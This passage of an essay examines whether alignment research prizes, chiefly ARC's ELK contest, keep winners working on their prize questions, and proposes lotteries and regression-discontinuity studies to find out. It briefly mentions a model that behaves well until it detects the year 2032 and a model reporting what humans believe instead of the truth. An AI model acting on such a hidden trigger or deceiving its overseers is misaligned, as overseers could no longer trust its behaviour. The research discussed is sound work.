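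Marks expected the same procedure to fail on ELK itself. A model might have one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans", and researchers had no good way to tell which was which. This is the human simulator problem from ARC's report, so two years after the contest he faced much the same problem, though with better tools. His later work has looked for ways around it. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), he, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained many copies of a model to behave in different ways that they chose, then trained a single add-on that gets every copy to describe what it learned.

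Hilton went on to work for the contest's organizer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the first round, ARC gave him $10,000 for one proposal and split $5,000 between him and Holly Mandel for another. His posts suggest that he was still at OpenAI in August 2022, and by June 2023 he had co-written an announcement that ARC was hiring. He is now ARC's vice president of research, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*.

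Hilton's subject changed along with ARC's. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) is a talk on how to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure that is too rare to turn up in random tests. One example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Asking whether such a model is hiding something is close to ELK, but estimating how often it would fail is a different task. Whether Hilton left the prize question depends on how strictly it is defined, because ARC thinks the answer lies in this newer work.

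Ruthenis comes closest of the five to being an unfunded winner. His forum page, *Thane Ruthenis*, describes him as an agent-foundations researcher, someone who works on the basic theory of what goals and agents are. In September 2025 he published a series of posts on building models of the world that people could interpret. On the page, he asks for donations of $1,000 or more and offers readers small prizes of $5 to $100 for finding flaws in his plan.

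On Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, one supporter estimated that a prizewinner needed at least $40,000 a year to keep working full time, and hoped that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay it. His known prize winnings would have covered less than five months at that rate. He continued anyway, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the money explanation. But he spent part of his time asking for money, and he moved away from both prize questions as the organizers had posed them.

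All five stayed in AI safety, and Thornley and Turner worked on their prize questions for more than two years after being paid. This fits the prediction that funded winners continue. It also counts against difficulty as a complete explanation, because salaried people kept finding things to do on hard questions. But persistence may have led to paid positions as much as the reverse. A winner who keeps publishing is more likely to get a job offer, and would then look in hindsight like a funded person who continued.

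These five are also a poor sample. They won about eight of the more than 50 main prizes in the three contests, and they are the ones with profile pages, papers and talks. ARC's list identifies one $10,000 winner from the first ELK round only as "P", so nobody outside ARC could tell whether P kept working on alignment. Unsuccessful entrants would be even harder to trace, and the spare-time and money explanations matter most for them.

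### Too many changes at once

Comparing whole contests doesn't make up for having too few individuals to study. The ELK contest drew far more entries than the AI Alignment Prize, but the money had also risen more than fourfold, the question was much narrower, a research organization looking for staff had replaced volunteers as the organizer, and three years had passed. Any of these changes could explain the difference. At least four factors changed, and a formula with only two adjustable factors can perfectly fit any results from three contests.

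When someone new takes up a question, they also tend to bring money, an organizer and a venue together. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting true answers from a model on tasks too hard for people to check. On political statements, most of the methods picked up a statement's political leaning instead of its truth, and no method did reliably well on all the challenges. The problem is close to the one ARC posed in 2022, and Canavan and colleagues worked on it through MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic. Programs like these provide supervision, colleagues and usually some pay, so the result could support any of the money, organizer and venue explanations.

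The field around the contests was also growing. MATS had 31 fellows and seven mentors in the summer of 2022, and its winter 2026 cohort offers streams in London, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area, on subjects from theory to biosecurity. This growth gives winners more chances of a job in alignment, so more of them should stay in the field. It also gives them more questions to choose from, so fewer may keep working on the one that won them a prize. The number of winners in the field could therefore rise while the number of papers on the prize question falls.

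Entry totals from 2018 and 2026 don't measure the same kind of interest, because language models can now write most of an entry. An entry in 2018 usually meant that somebody had thought about alignment for at least a few evenings, while one in 2026 may mean that somebody left a program running overnight. The Alignment Research Center lists experimenting with language models among its reasons for running its 2026 contest, but it isn't sure it will be able to draw general insights from entries that a model mostly wrote. Posts after a payout also take less effort to write now.

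Several things can change between rounds of even a single contest. When AIcrowd opened Phase 1 of ARC's 2026 contest, it added prize money and made the problem harder on the same day. For Phase 2, it cut each team's submission limit from 50 a day to 10. Submissions would almost certainly fall between those phases, even if nobody had lost interest.

### Following every entrant

A better study would begin with the organizer's full list of entrants, including those who won nothing. Before looking at anyone's later work, the researchers would have to decide what counts as continuing, such as at least one piece of work on the prize question in the second year after the payout, as judged by someone who doesn't know who won. They would also ask each person about their job, their hours and, if they stopped, why, since much of the work never becomes public.

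It is fairer to compare people just above the award line with people just below it than to compare all winners with all losers, which would be misleading because winners are probably better at the work and keener on it. If luck decided which side of the line people fell on, the two groups should be much alike except for the prize, and a later difference between them is probably an effect of winning. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. ARC admitted that its standards had varied a little, which would help such a study because inconsistent judging makes results near the line somewhat random.

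Entrants' answers about their jobs and hours would help separate the explanations. If winning made only people with no other research funding more likely to continue, that would support the money explanation. If hardly anyone on either side of the prize cutoff continued, the question may have been too hard or the entrants too busy, and their stated reasons might show which.

ELK is the obvious contest to start with, since ARC gave $1,000 honorable mentions to entries that fell short of a prize. But even ELK is too small. Suppose that 16 of the 32 prizewinners continued and only 6 of the 24 honorable mentions did, which is 50 percent against 25. Over both groups, 22 of 56 people continued, a share of 0.393. The standard error of the difference is then

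√(0.393 × 0.607 × (1/32 + 1/24)) ≈ 0.132,

so z = 0.25 / 0.132 ≈ 1.9, and p is about 0.06. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p of about 0.10. So a prize that appeared to double the rate of continuing would still leave room for doubt.

The real comparison would be weaker than this. There are fewer than 32 separate winners because some people, including Hilton, won more than once, and not all of the winners were near the line. If only half of each group were near it, and the same shares continued, the figures would be 8 of 16 and 3 of 12, and p would rise to about 0.18.

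A study would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 50 and 25 percent. If the true figures were 35 and 25 percent, it would need about 330 in each, which is more than entered the three contests combined. Data from one contest wouldn't be enough to answer the question, but several organizers could pool their lists if they kept them and used the same definition of continuing.

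This design also measures only the effect of winning. Everyone in it entered a contest, so it can't show how many would have worked on the question without one. And winning combines money, recognition and some attention from the judges. ARC once separated the money from the rest by accident, when it judged Karnofsky's proposals worth a prize but could not pay him. But he is only one case, and he had a full-time job elsewhere.

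### Cheaper tests

A lottery would separate the effect of money from the effect of recognition. After a contest, a funder could invite every entrant above a modest standard to apply for a small grant to continue, then draw the recipients at random. The two groups would be comparable, with no need to decide who was near the award line. If the grant holders did no more work on the question a year later than the others, a lack of money was probably not what held them back.

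At $5,000 each, 58 grants would cost $290,000, slightly more than ARC spent on all its ELK prizes. A funder that already planned to give follow-on grants could learn this at almost no extra cost by drawing lots among the applicants it found hard to rank. A draw loses little when the judges can't tell applicants apart, and it takes less of their time, though funders might dislike leaving such choices to chance.

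Organizers could test the organizer explanation without paying anyone a grant by running the same kind of lottery for feedback. Giving an hour of detailed feedback to each of 58 losing entrants drawn at random, and none to another 58, would take 58 hours of an expert's time. A commenter under the 2019 *Announcement*, evidently Vanessa Kosoy, offered about four hours a week to mentor new researchers and wasn't sure how to let them know. At that rate, one person could finish the feedback in about 15 weeks.

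Mentors are scarce, however, and a reply in the same discussion suggested that they teach teams or that newcomers help each other. The organizer could also assign these arrangements by lottery, putting a random half of the interested entrants into small groups with a shared deadline three months away and leaving the other half alone. The groups and deadline would give those entrants a basic venue.

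Even without an experiment, organizers could ask on the entry form how many hours a week entrants expect to spend on the problem after the deadline, and who would pay for that time. Asking again a year later would distinguish those who had planned to stop from those who had hoped to continue but couldn't. Since the hackathon teams mostly abandoned their plans, the first answers would be of little use without the second.

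AIcrowd could do something similar now, because it has records of which teams entered each phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge. After the contest pays its last prize, AIcrowd could leave the grading software running for a year and count the teams that still submit.
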